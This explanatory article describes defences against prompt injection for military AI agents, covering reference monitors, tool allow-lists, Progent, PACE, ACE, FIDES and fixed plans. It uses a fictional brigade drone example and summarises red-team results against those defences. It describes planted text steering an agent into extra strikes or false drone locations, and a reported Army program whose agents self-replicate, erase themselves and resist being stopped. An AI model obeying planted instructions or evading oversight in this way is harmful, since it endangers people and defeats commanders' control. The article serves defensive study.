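# Isolation Architectures for AI Agents with Weapons or Network Authority

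## What a military AI agent is and how enemy text can steer it

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it call tools and see their results. Armed forces have begun to use agents to read intelligence reports, sift imagery, monitor computer networks and draft options for commanders. Some agents can also send messages, move sensors or change network settings. Much of what agents read comes from places where an enemy can write. An isolation architecture is a way of arranging the software around the model so that nothing the model reads can decide what the system does. Most of these designs for language models date from 2024 to 2026, but the ideas behind them come from 1970s computer security.

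### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, and the software around it turns that text into action. The software gives the model an officer's request and a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes back either an answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The software runs the tool, appends the result to everything the model has seen so far, and feeds the whole text in again. This repeats until the model writes an answer. The officer's request and the contents of any document fetched along the way therefore end up in the same text.

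In a fictional example, an officer at a brigade headquarters types a request for an agent to find the launcher reported near the bridge and put a drone over it. The agent has five tools.

| Tool | What it does | Changes something outside the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| search_reports | Fetches reports that match a place or a time | No |
| extract | Pulls a stated item, such as a location, out of a report | No |
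| task_sensor | Sends a drone to a location | Yes |
| send_message | Sends text to a named recipient | Yes |
| nominate_target | Puts a location on the list that staff review for strikes | Yes |

Tool calls marked "yes" are consequential actions. On an ordinary day the agent searches for reports about the bridge and finds four. It extracts the launcher's location, sends an available drone there and tells the officer what it did. Only the tool call that sends the drone changes anything in the world.

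Two of the four reports came from the brigade's own patrols over an authenticated link. The other two came from public posts and from messages that residents passed on, where the enemy can plant text. These two are untrusted input, which means anything an adversary could have written or altered, even if it is true. The enemy also knows how the system works, but cannot touch the officer's terminal, the model's parameters or the software that runs the tools. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly these powers as the standard threat model in this literature.

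### Prompt injection

Suppose one of the residents' messages contains a sentence written for the agent rather than a human reader, and the agent obeys it. The officer asked for a drone, but the agent may also nominate a target. This is prompt injection, which means placing content where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction.

Web applications had a similar security flaw in the 2000s. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them because the program had pasted the visitor's text into its own command. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which set the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text, so the database never parses that text as a command. This fix relied little on better detection of malicious text. Narisetty and colleagues argue that the same fix is hard to apply to language models because a database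 language has a grammar that software can use to tell code from data. English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

### Control flow and data flow

Either the agent's control flow or its data flow can go wrong at the bridge, and the designs differ mainly in which of these they address. Control flow is which actions the agent takes and in what order, and data flow is which values reach which actions. The officer's request implies a control flow: search, extract, send the drone, reply. If planted text leads the agent to call nominate_target, the enemy has changed the control flow.

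Now suppose the planted message contains no instruction, only a false location for the launcher. The agent makes the same calls in the same order, and the drone flies to an empty field. The enemy has changed only the data flow. The agent has worked correctly from false information, as a human staff officer might have. In a mixed case, planted text leads the model to misreport a location that a genuine report gives correctly. This is a prompt injection, but the agent still acts in the order the officer wanted.

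A design can therefore protect the control flow completely and still put the drone in the wrong place.

### What armed forces are fielding

Real systems now also put reading and acting close together. In January 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) launched an AI Acceleration Strategy with seven flagship projects. One of them, Agent Network, concerns agents that help commanders plan campaigns, manage battles and work through the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it), according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

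The Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the project. The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

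On the day of that announcement, Bloomberg reported that the US military had revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at. Officials had approved the revision in April without disclosing it publicly. Its new chapter on the future of targeting says that humans currently initiate actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever tool they use. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions." Earlier that month, a presidential memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in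 weapons.

The official statements and the doctrine do not strictly contradict each other, since the statements concern present systems and the chapter concerns future ones. But the assurance covers only the selection and striking of targets and "critical" decisions. It may not cover moving a drone or sending a message, which are consequential actions that an enemy would like to control. And a commander who approves an option within seconds is approving something that an agent assembled from what it read.

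Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, drew on 179 data sources in the Middle East command's 2024 deployment, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Its language-model features include assistants with their own information and tools. In the same interface, an operator can pick a target that AI has detected, compare the available aircraft and other strike assets, and order the strike. In May 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the Iran operation (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He also said that over 60,000 agents had been deployed through the department's general AI service, though the examples he gave were office work such as looking up statutes. By September, more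 than 100,000 personnel used Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Some of the sources are open to an enemy, since anyone can write a news post. US special operations planners used agents from the firm Danti in a European exercise. According to the vendor, as relayed in ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform*, the material included open-source data and news feeds.

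Network defence raises the same issue, since an intruder's traffic is part of what the defending agent reads. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that his agents had worked inside the Army's part of the military network with humans checking them. Under Project Griffin, the Army is buying more agents to respond to attacks, but it has not yet decided which actions they may take. Eubank expects to loosen the guardrails step by step.

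### Why training the model is not enough

Developers try to prevent this by training the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, and by filtering its inputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested twelve published defences, which ranged from extra wording in the prompt to retraining the model and screening its inputs. Most had originally reported attack success near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. The team instead adapted its attacks to each defence, using automated search, ample computing power and a contest with over 500 participants. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two of the prompting defences had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but over 95% of the adapted attacks succeeded against them.

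This evidence is limited because some of the twelve defences guard against a user who wants forbidden content from a chatbot, which is a different problem from a planted report. The study also tested only whether each defence could be broken, without trying to measure the effort required. Still, it undermines the assumption that a defence that resists a list of old attacks will also resist an attacker.

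Training on more attacks of the same sort may not help much. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH retrained a small model separately on two collections of successful attacks. New attacks succeeded in up to 47.5% of tasks against the version trained on 7,132 attacks, and in up to 27.5% against the version trained on 4,282. The researchers attribute this at least partly to many attacks in the larger collection being rewordings of one another. The evidence is thin, since the test had 40 tasks, chosen because they were already weak spots, and the gap is 19 tasks against 11. The same pattern did appear in three of the team's four setups.

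Persistence matters as much as ingenuity. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, against attacks chosen because they had worked on several models. One attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63.0%, by the figures in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some rivals reached 92%. If every attempt had been an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred of them would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some tasks evidently held out where others gave way. That is comforting about those tasks, but nobody knows in advance which they are. Anthropic itself wrote in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with a release, that the model "is not immune." (Narisetty and colleagues attach the 4.7% and 63.0% to coding tasks. Anthropic's separate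 coding test gave 0.3% to 0.7% at one attempt and 10.0% to 17.5% at two hundred.)

Newer models do far better. Anthropic has since retired that benchmark for one that is harder to saturate, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, so the old and new figures are not comparable. On the new benchmark, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. In December, Gray Swan launched a public scoreboard, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates within fifteen attacks ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

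The weak end of that range matters to armed forces because it includes Nemotron, an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, which suits a network cut off from the internet. Open-weight models generally did worse on the tracker. CSIS notes that classified networks severely limit which models are available. It also describes how the Pentagon, after a contract dispute in 2026, required its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, although Claude had powered Maven's language features until then. A force may therefore be unable to keep using a model that scored well.

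A model's score in one setting also does not carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test, VentureBeat reported, but in a graphical interface without added safeguards, attackers broke through 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. Opus 5 appears much more resistant. Only 0.56% of attempts against it succeeded in Anthropic's coding test, but at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Adding software that inspects incoming material reduced the number of compromised scenarios to 4. In web browsing, with another classifier added to block dangerous tool calls, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, each tested with ten attempts.

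Anthropic points out that these tests favour the attacker, who practises on the same scenarios the test uses. Real attackers seldom know the target system, and repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. This objection is fair and probably holds for most criminals, but it is weaker in war, where an enemy staff can often see whether a drone turned up, has months to prepare, and loses little when a planted message fails.

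A more serious problem is that an attack success rate measured in testing does not predict the rate in service, because an adversary looks for the inputs that get through. Certifiers can accept failure rates for engines and radios because wear and chance cause those failures, so test results do predict performance in service. A measured 2% describes only one pool of attacks, and certifiers must also account for attacks that nobody has written yet. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that defences inside the model reduce incidents and are worth having as one layer but give no guarantee, which seems right.

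### The reference monitor

Any guarantee has to come from outside the model. It usually comes from a reference monitor, a small non-AI program that checks every action against a policy, the written rules for what the agent may do. The model still writes tool calls, but before the software runs one, the monitor compares the tool's name and values with the policy and allows or refuses the call. It applies the same rules even if a planted message has persuaded the model to make the call.

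This works only if the monitor meets three requirements. First, every action must pass through it. If the agent at the bridge could also save a file that another program reads and forwards to the drone, it could bypass the check on task_sensor. Second, the monitor must be tamper-proof, so that neither the agent nor anyone who writes to its inputs can edit the policy or switch the monitor off. Third, it must be small enough for people to examine in full and confirm that it does what the policy requires. A language model falls far short of this last requirement, so a second model that screens the first makes a poor monitor. It also reads the same planted text and can be steered by it. Nearly all published tests of proper monitors used fixed sets of attacks, the same method that made the twelve defences look stronger than they were.

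A monitor is also only as good as its policy, and a good policy can be hard to write even for the officer's request. The officer did not ask for a strike, so a rule that refuses nominate_target is easy to write, and it holds whatever the reports contain. A rule for the drone is harder. The monitor receives a call to task_sensor with a location close to the bridge, as the officer wanted, but nothing in the call shows whether the location came from a patrol or from the enemy.

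## Tool allow-lists and how finely they must be drawn

The simplest policy a reference monitor can apply is an allow-list, which names the tools an agent may use. It can also specify which argument values the agent may pass, such as the drone and location in a call to task_sensor. The monitor refuses every other call. This blocks harmful calls unless the list permits them, whereas a list of forbidden calls lets through any harmful call its writers did not think of.

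For the officer's request at the bridge, an allow-list of three tool names would be enough: search_reports, extract and task_sensor. That list blocks nominate_target and send_message, but it still permits task_sensor calls with any location.

### How many calls a rule permits

Suppose the brigade has 4 drones and covers a square 100 km on a side, and that task_sensor, the only permitted tool, accepts any cell 100 m on a side. The square holds 1,000 × 1,000 cells, so the tool allows 4 million different calls. If the allow-list also limits the agent to one drone and a square 10 km on a side around the bridge, 100 × 100 cells remain, which makes 10,000 calls. These two conditions remove 99.75% of the calls a hijacked agent could make.

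Allow-lists can go further still, and it helps to separate five levels.

| Level | Example rule | Calls to task_sensor that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The agent may call task_sensor | 4,000,000 |
| Argument | Only with drone 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Argument range | Only with drone 2, inside the 10 km square | 10,000 |
| Mission state | The same, while no friendly helicopters are using that airspace | 10,000 or none, depending on the moment |
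| Rate or total budget | The same, at most three times in the mission | 10,000 each time, for three calls |

The monitor can apply a tool, argument or range rule by looking at the call alone. A mission-state rule needs facts from a source that an enemy cannot write to. If information about the helicopters came from the same reports as information about the launcher, an enemy could grant or revoke the permission by planting text in those reports. Budgets are easier to enforce because the monitor can count the calls itself.

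The count measures how much choice is left to an enemy who fully controls the model, not how much harm that enemy could do. A list that permits nominate_target for one location may be more dangerous than a list that permits 10,000 drone positions, and an enemy who plants a false sighting inside the 10 km square still gets a drone flight. But an engineer can calculate the count before fielding the system, and it does not depend on which attacks the testers tried.

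### The action-selector pattern

The strictest kind of allow-list also keeps the model from seeing the results of its own calls. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this the action-selector pattern. The model reads the user's request and picks from a fixed set of actions, some of which may have blanks to fill in. The software runs the action and shows the result to the user but never to the model, so text planted in a retrieved report cannot steer the model.

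For the brigade, the menu might offer "show recent reports near a named crossing" and "send a drone to a named crossing". With five crossings and four drones, task_sensor shrinks to 20 possible calls. When the officer asks where the launcher is, the model picks the first action and four reports appear on screen, which the officer has to read to work out the location. If the launcher is in a wood 3 km from the bridge, no action on the menu will send a drone there.

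Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find this drawback when they apply the pattern to an assistant that searches a user's files. Whoever designs the commands has to do most of the work, and the assistant loses most of its ability to search loosely, which was the reason for using a language model. The pattern suits routine jobs that need only a short list of commands, but it suits the bridge badly because the officer wanted the assistant to find the launcher in a pile of reports.

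Its protection also depends on the request containing no untrusted text, which is no longer true once an officer pastes in a resident's message. In a customer-service version by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, software matches each request to the nearest entry on a list of approved requests. A manipulated request can still be matched to the wrong entry, but they presume that every entry is safe to run. That is reasonable for a furniture shop, but when a brigade has only 4 drones, each flight to the wrong crossing leaves one fewer for other work.

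### Progent: checking each call against rules

Most useful agents have to read the results of their calls. For these agents, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a reference monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor's policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, which can be equalities, numerical limits, set membership or text patterns. A rule for the bridge could allow task_sensor when the drone is 2, the column is between 400 and 499, and the row is between 600 and 699.

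When the agent writes a tool call, the monitor checks it against the rules for that tool, starting with the forbidding rules. If one matches, the monitor refuses the call. Otherwise, it allows the call only if an allowing rule matches. After a refusal, the software can stop the agent, ask the user, or tell the agent why and let it try another way.

Much of Progent's advantage comes from its conditions on tool arguments. Shi and colleagues compared it with a defence that only removes whole tools before the agent starts. That defence did worse on both security and usefulness because it had to either withhold a tool entirely or permit every use of it.

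People write some of the rules by hand. An organisation, a developer and a user can each contribute standing rules, which are ranked by priority and stay fixed during every task. The monitor consults a lower layer only if the higher one neither allows nor forbids the call. If the layers follow a chain of command, a brigade therefore cannot forbid a call that its division explicitly allows. Higher headquarters would do better to write prohibitions and leave permissions to the units below.

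Hand-written rules cannot cover every request, so in Progent a language model writes the rest. It reads the user's request and the list of tools, and drafts a policy for that task before the agent has fetched any data an attacker could have written. As the agent works, the model can propose changes. It first checks, without seeing the latest result, whether a change may be needed, and only then reads the result and drafts the new policy.

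Reading the result exposes the drafting model to planted text, so Progent adds a check that doesn't use a model. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, determines whether the new policy permits any call that the old one refused. If it doesn't, the change takes effect at once. If it does, a person or a setting chosen beforehand decides whether to allow the change.

This protects against silent widening, but it does not ensure that the policy is right. The solver compares each draft only with the one before it, so nothing checks the first draft against what the officer meant. Narisetty and colleagues observe that having a model write the policy makes it harder to meet the requirement that people can verify a reference monitor. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people also make mistakes when they write rules by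 hand, and warns that text planted in a result may loosen the policy. With the solver in place, that loosening needs approval, so the weak point becomes a tired officer or a setting that approves everything.

Narrowing an agent's permissions can also be unsafe. In Shi and colleagues' running example, the agent looks up the user's name on a messaging service, and the policy then permits messages to that name only. At the bridge, the agent would read a location in a report, and the policy would then permit flights to that location only. If the enemy wrote the report, the monitor will permit flights to the empty field and refuse flights to the launcher's real position. Losing a permission is an inconvenience for the user of an office assistant, but in war the enemy is often trying to stop the other side from looking.

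Progent also does nothing about false statements in the agent's written answer to the officer, because it checks only tool calls. When a user adds it to a finished product without changing the code, it cannot cover the product's built-in tools, which breaks the requirement that every action pass through the monitor.

### Harmless calls in a harmful order

Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of one call. Some harm appears only when several calls add up.

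Suppose each of the 4 drones watches one quarter of the brigade's square. Four officers use the agent at the same time, and each request comes with a tight rule that permits one drone and one 10 km square. If all four small squares lie in the south-west, four permitted flights leave the other three quarters unwatched. An enemy could cause this by planting a few sightings. To prevent it, the monitor needs a rule about the state of the whole brigade, such as refusing any flight that leaves a quarter without a drone. The monitor must then cover every agent the brigade runs and know where every drone is. Under this rule, however, no drone can leave its quarter to help a neighbour until another takes its place.

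A sequence of tool calls can also reveal what the brigade is interested in. Suppose the brigade plans to cross a river at one of five crossings, and in a week the agent sends a drone to the chosen crossing five times and to each of the others once. Anyone on the far bank who counts the nine flights can guess the plan. The brigade could hide it by looking at every crossing five times, but that takes 25 flights. The enemy can also probe by planting a false report of a launcher at each crossing and noting which ones the brigade checks.

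Tools that only read have the same weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the case of an assistant that can only find and move files. Planted text could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public drive. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives a hypothetical military example from Garrett Lee of the software firm Broadcom. An AI system with access to maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data could work out which units will struggle in the next 60 days, although no single document contains that assessment. Lee sells security products, but his reasoning is sound, and it applies to the common shortcut of permitting non-sensitive reading tools for every task, as Shi and colleagues did in one of their main tests.

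A newer design, *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reaches some of the higher levels of the list. It derives the agent's permission from the user's authenticated request alone, so nothing the model writes can create or widen it. The permission is limited by purpose, resource and arguments, and has a budget and an expiry time. In the bridge mission, this would cap the flights and end the permission when the mission ends, but a budget for one request would not stop four officers from emptying three quarters of the square. The evidence needs careful reading because Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for a strict configuration but ran all their experiments on a looser one, which can restore some calls that part of the system had blocked.

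### Project Griffin and IRON

In August 2026, the US Army asked industry for something close to this layer, called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). It falls under Project Griffin, the Army's pilot for agents that respond to network attacks (IC News, *Army seeks Project Griffin*). IRON is to take in security alerts, separate real threats from false alarms and act on the real ones, for example by isolating a computer or blocking traffic. It must also open a service ticket for every action, which gives the Army an audit trail.

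The agents are meant to act through "policy enforcement points", existing security products such as Microsoft Defender, rather than change the network directly, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. The permitted commands fall under seven functions for now, from temporary firewall blocks to patching software. Administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the "confidence thresholds" that determine the level of response. They also get a master kill switch that stops pending actions at the higher tiers within seconds, and an undo function that reverses commands the agents have triggered.

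The seven functions amount to an allow-list at the level of tools, and the brigade's drones show how much such a list can still permit. The same function may isolate a clerk's laptop or, with a different argument, the server that carries requests for artillery fire.

The thresholds do not fill this gap, because confidence is calculated from network traffic, some of which an intruder produces. If the Army lets IRON isolate any computer once it is 95% confident of a compromise, an intruder could take the artillery server offline by making it look infected. A rule that exempts the server by name would apply at any level of confidence. Thresholds are still useful against ordinary error. The Vanguard USA reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, put the success rate of the Army's existing detection system at roughly 90%, though that figure does not separate missed attacks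 from false alarms.

In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. Pugh had said the first awards would cover the part that takes action, with responses "within prescribed parameters of a human operator", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The protection those parameters give will depend on how finely the Army draws them.

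### Which actions anyone can undo

An undo function makes a looser list tolerable, since a mistake that an operator can reverse costs less. But few military actions reverse cleanly.

| Action | What an undo restores | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic for a time | The connection | Messages that failed or arrived late |
| Patch a computer | The old software, if someone kept a copy | Time offline |
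| Send a drone | The drone's position, after a flight back | What happened in its old sector, and what the enemy learned from seeing it |
| Nominate a target | The staff's list, until someone acts on it | Anything done on the strength of it |
| Send a message | Nothing, once someone has read it | The reader's ignorance |
| Strike | Nothing | Lives and equipment |

An undo restores a system's earlier settings, but it cannot recover lost time or take back disclosed information. For most of these actions, the practical question is how long the undo stays useful. A wrong firewall block that an operator notices in two minutes may do no harm, but the same block during a fire mission may do a great deal. The kill switch has a similar limit because it stops pending actions, and an action that IRON completes in a second is pending only briefly.

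PACE treats a call as low-risk only if designers have labelled all its effects reversible, it sends no data to a sensitive destination, and it leaves no lasting side effect. A temporary block might qualify, but a drone flight in view of the enemy should not. Assigning the labels requires military judgement. It makes sense to put the tightest ranges and budgets on actions that cannot be undone.

Some Army plans take the opposite approach. Help Net Security, drawing on documents obtained by The Intercept, describes an offensive program codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would enter an enemy's network, copy themselves to nearby machines and then erase themselves. The documents define neutralising a target as disabling it, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. The agents should report back as little as possible, so nobody could easily stop or reverse what they do. Operators can set triggers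 beforehand for what and where to attack, which is a kind of allow-list. But if the program that enforces it travels with the agent, it will run on enemy computers, where nobody can guarantee that it is tamper-proof. It is not known whether a working tool exists.

### Too long to maintain or too narrow to use

The obvious objection to allow-lists is that no one can draw them well. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy loose enough for every task is too broad to block attacks, while one written for a single task is too narrow for any other. A brigade's situation changes hourly, so a list covering every legitimate combination of drone, place and time would be out of date before anyone finished it. Officers whose agent keeps refusing sensible requests will ask for a looser list and probably get it.

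Nobody has to list the permitted calls one by one. The rule for the bridge permits 10,000 calls with three conditions, and a rule for a square ten times as wide would be just as short. Orders already specify much of what the rules need, such as the brigade's area, its drones and when the airspace is open, so staff can fill in a template for each mission. A few standing prohibitions can stay the same for months. For the rest, a model can draft the narrow rules and a person can approve the exceptions. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval, and the system cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% even when every approval request was granted automatically.

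Restricting a tool's arguments works well for drones and firewalls, whose arguments are numbers and names. It works less well for send_message, because a rule can limit the recipients but can't define harmless text with a numerical range. The alternative is to replace free text with a form that has fixed fields, such as unit, place, time and type of vehicle, but officers will sometimes need to say something that doesn't fit any field.

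The 6% figure also comes from office work, where tasks don't change while the agent is working on them. If the launcher drives 2 km beyond the permitted square, the agent has to ask for a wider one, and the officer has to answer quickly. The agent would make this request because of a new report that the launcher has moved, and a planted report would prompt the same request.

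## Fixed plans and replanning on new information

An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one, so anyone who can write to the results can influence the steps. Plan-then-execute removes this influence by having the agent commit to its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, then follow the list whatever it finds. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the control flow as "locked in" once the agent has committed to the plan.

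### Plan-then-execute at the bridge

The officer again asks the agent to find the launcher near the bridge and put a drone over it. A planning model reads this request and the descriptions of the five tools, and writes a plan:

1. Call search_reports for the bridge.
2. Call extract on the results to get the launcher's location.
3. Call task_sensor with drone 2 and the location from step 2.
4. Tell the officer what the reports contained and where the drone went.

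The software stores the plan and runs it line by line. The reference monitor refuses every call except the next one in the plan. The residents' messages first reach a model at step 2, when the plan can no longer change. A planted request for a strike has no effect, because no step calls nominate_target. A request for a second flight also fails, because the plan contains only one.

Planted text can still change the location. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. An attacker who writes in the calendar cannot add a call, but can rewrite the whole body of the email. In the bridge example, the plan leaves the grid cell to be filled in. If an allow-list keeps drone 2 within the 10 km square, the enemy can still choose any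 cell inside it, but for only one flight. The plan fixes which calls happen, while the allow-list limits what goes into them.

The officer can also read all four lines before anything runs, which is much easier than approving calls one at a time during a task. But, like the action-selector pattern, the design does not protect against untrusted text that the officer pastes into the request.

### ACE: planning without seeing the tools

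A planning model that never sees a report still reads the descriptions of its tools, and outsiders may write some of those. For example, a contractor might write the description of a satellite service that a brigade uses. *ACE*, a paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security conference, describes an attack of this kind on an earlier design called IsolateGPT. A user asked for the fare from two taxi services. One service's description contained an instruction to leave out the other, and the planning model followed it.

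ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) splits planning in two. The abstract planner is a model that reads only the user's request and, if necessary, a trusted note about the setting. Without seeing the real tools, it invents the tools the task needs, gives each a name, a description and fixed input and output types, and writes a short program that uses them. For the bridge it might invent FindReports, ExtractLocation and ObserveCell, where ObserveCell accepts only a grid cell.

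The concrete planner then looks for real tools that can do these jobs. It discards tools whose descriptions are too different from the job's, and a model judges each remaining pair of job and tool separately. Because the model considers one real tool at a time, a hostile description cannot affect how the model judges other tools, but it can still exaggerate what its own tool does. Suppose both task_sensor and the contractor's satellite service qualify for ObserveCell.

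Each tool has a clearance, and the user states how sensitive the request is. Before anything runs, a non-AI program follows every value through the plan and rejects any choice of tools that would pass a value to a tool not cleared for it. In one of the paper's examples, it blocks a plan to load bank details and send them through an email tool cleared only for personal data. At the bridge, the launcher's location may come from a secret patrol report. If the satellite service has no clearance for secret data, ACE has to use the drone.

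The check also covers branches and loops, where information can leak indirectly. Suppose a plan sends a public message only when a secret report mentions a launcher. The message then reveals that the report mentions a launcher, even if it contains no word of the report. ACE prevents this by treating everything inside a branch as dependent on the value the branch tests.

During the run, ACE isolates each tool in its own container and checks that the tool's output has the expected type. In the taxi test, the hostile service returned sentences instead of a fare, so ACE showed an error for that service and the correct fare for the other. A false grid cell would still pass this check because it has the right type.

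ACE's plans are programs in a restricted form of Python. Li, Mallick and colleagues acknowledge that Python's behavior is too complex for them to formally guarantee that the privacy checks are sound. They suggest a purpose-built language as future work.

### Which tasks a fixed plan can finish

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that introduced Microsoft's FIDES design, give an exact test for whether a fixed plan can work. They describe a task by a request, a set of tools and the set of states that the data might be in. For each state d, let S(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, with their final answers, that complete the task in that state. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to every one of these sets:

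S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂) ∩ S(d₃) ∩ … ≠ ∅

A task is data-independent if one sequence of calls works whatever the data contain, and data-dependent if no such sequence exists. In the paper's examples, "send whatever step 1 returned" counts as the same call regardless of the result, so forwarding the top three emails to a colleague is data-independent. Checking the emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar entry only if there is one is data-dependent, because the right calls depend on whether there is a request.

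The officer's request at the bridge looks simple, but it fails the test.

| What the reports contain | Calls that complete the task |
|---|---|
| One location for the launcher | Search, extract, send one drone |
| Two locations that conflict | Search, extract, send two drones |
| No launcher | Search, extract, send nothing |
| A launcher that has crossed into the next brigade's area | Search, extract, message the next brigade |

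No sequence appears in every row. The four-line plan is right only for the first row, and in the third row it has no location to give the drone.

Some military requests can be met with a fixed plan. An agent can forward the last three patrol reports to division, or photograph the bridge every hour, without reacting to anything it finds. But a staff more often wants the agent to react, for example by rerouting a convoy if the bridge is blocked or isolating every computer an intruder has reached. In the second case, even the number of tool calls depends on the data. Reconnaissance exists to change what a force does next, so most battlefield tasks are probably data-dependent.

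Office benchmarks contain fewer such tasks. In AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues classed 5% of the workspace tasks as data-dependent, 10% of the travel tasks and about 43% of the banking and messaging tasks. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) counted only 6 of 97 AgentDojo tasks that need a new plan or policy partway through. The second count is probably lower because a prepared yes-or-no check is enough for many data-dependent tasks. By either count, a design with fixed plans will look more useful on AgentDojo than it would at a brigade headquarters.

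A fixed plan can also fail when no enemy is involved. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that plans to fetch sales figures from a web address its owner has since retired. The agent can read this in the error message, but under a strict plan it can only repeat the failed call. At the bridge, a flat battery in drone 2 would have the same effect.

### Four ways to change a plan

An agent that has to react needs some way to change course, and each way leaves the enemy with some influence.

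| Way to replan | What the enemy can still choose | Delay when news arrives | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches written in advance | Which prepared branch runs, and the values in it | Almost none | The plan continues with the tools still in reach |
| A new plan from trusted data only | What the sensors see, and which equipment it disrupts | Seconds, plus the time for a sensor to look | The old plan continues on old data |
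| A new plan with less authority afterwards | Anything the restricted agent may still do | None for reading, a person's answer for acting | The agent can read but not act |
| Return to a commander | When the question comes, and the reports behind it | Minutes or longer | A default decided beforehand applies |

The delays matter because the launcher moves. In simulated tests, ACE took 11 to 48 seconds to plan and carry out a request. A launcher driving at 30 km/h would cover 90 to 400 metres in that time, or up to four grid cells. If an officer takes ten minutes to answer a question, the launcher could drive 5 km, from the bridge to the edge of the permitted square.

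#### Branches written in advance

A plan can include conditional branches, and ACE's planning language has if-statements and loops for this purpose. FIDES restricts the information that untrusted data can pass to a branch. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted reports and may answer only yes or no, or pick from a fixed list. The planning model receives only that answer. A yes or no carries one bit of information and a choice among eight options carries three, which is too little to contain an instruction.

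Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept such an answer even as the basis for a consequential action. This seems fine for a calendar entry, but one bit is enough to send away the only free drone or, if a branch calls nominate_target, to nominate a target. So the people who approve a plan must be willing to have any branch run on false information.

This becomes harder as the plan grows. A plan with 3 independent yes-or-no checks has up to 8 paths, which a staff officer can review, but one with 10 checks has up to 1,024. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) add in *Kaer* that a policy loose enough for every foreseeable event permits too much to protect the control flow. Some tasks also can't be laid out as branches in advance. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent repairing failing software, where each repair changes what fails next. Repelling a network intruder is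 similar, except that the intruder also chooses what fails next.

#### New plans from trusted data

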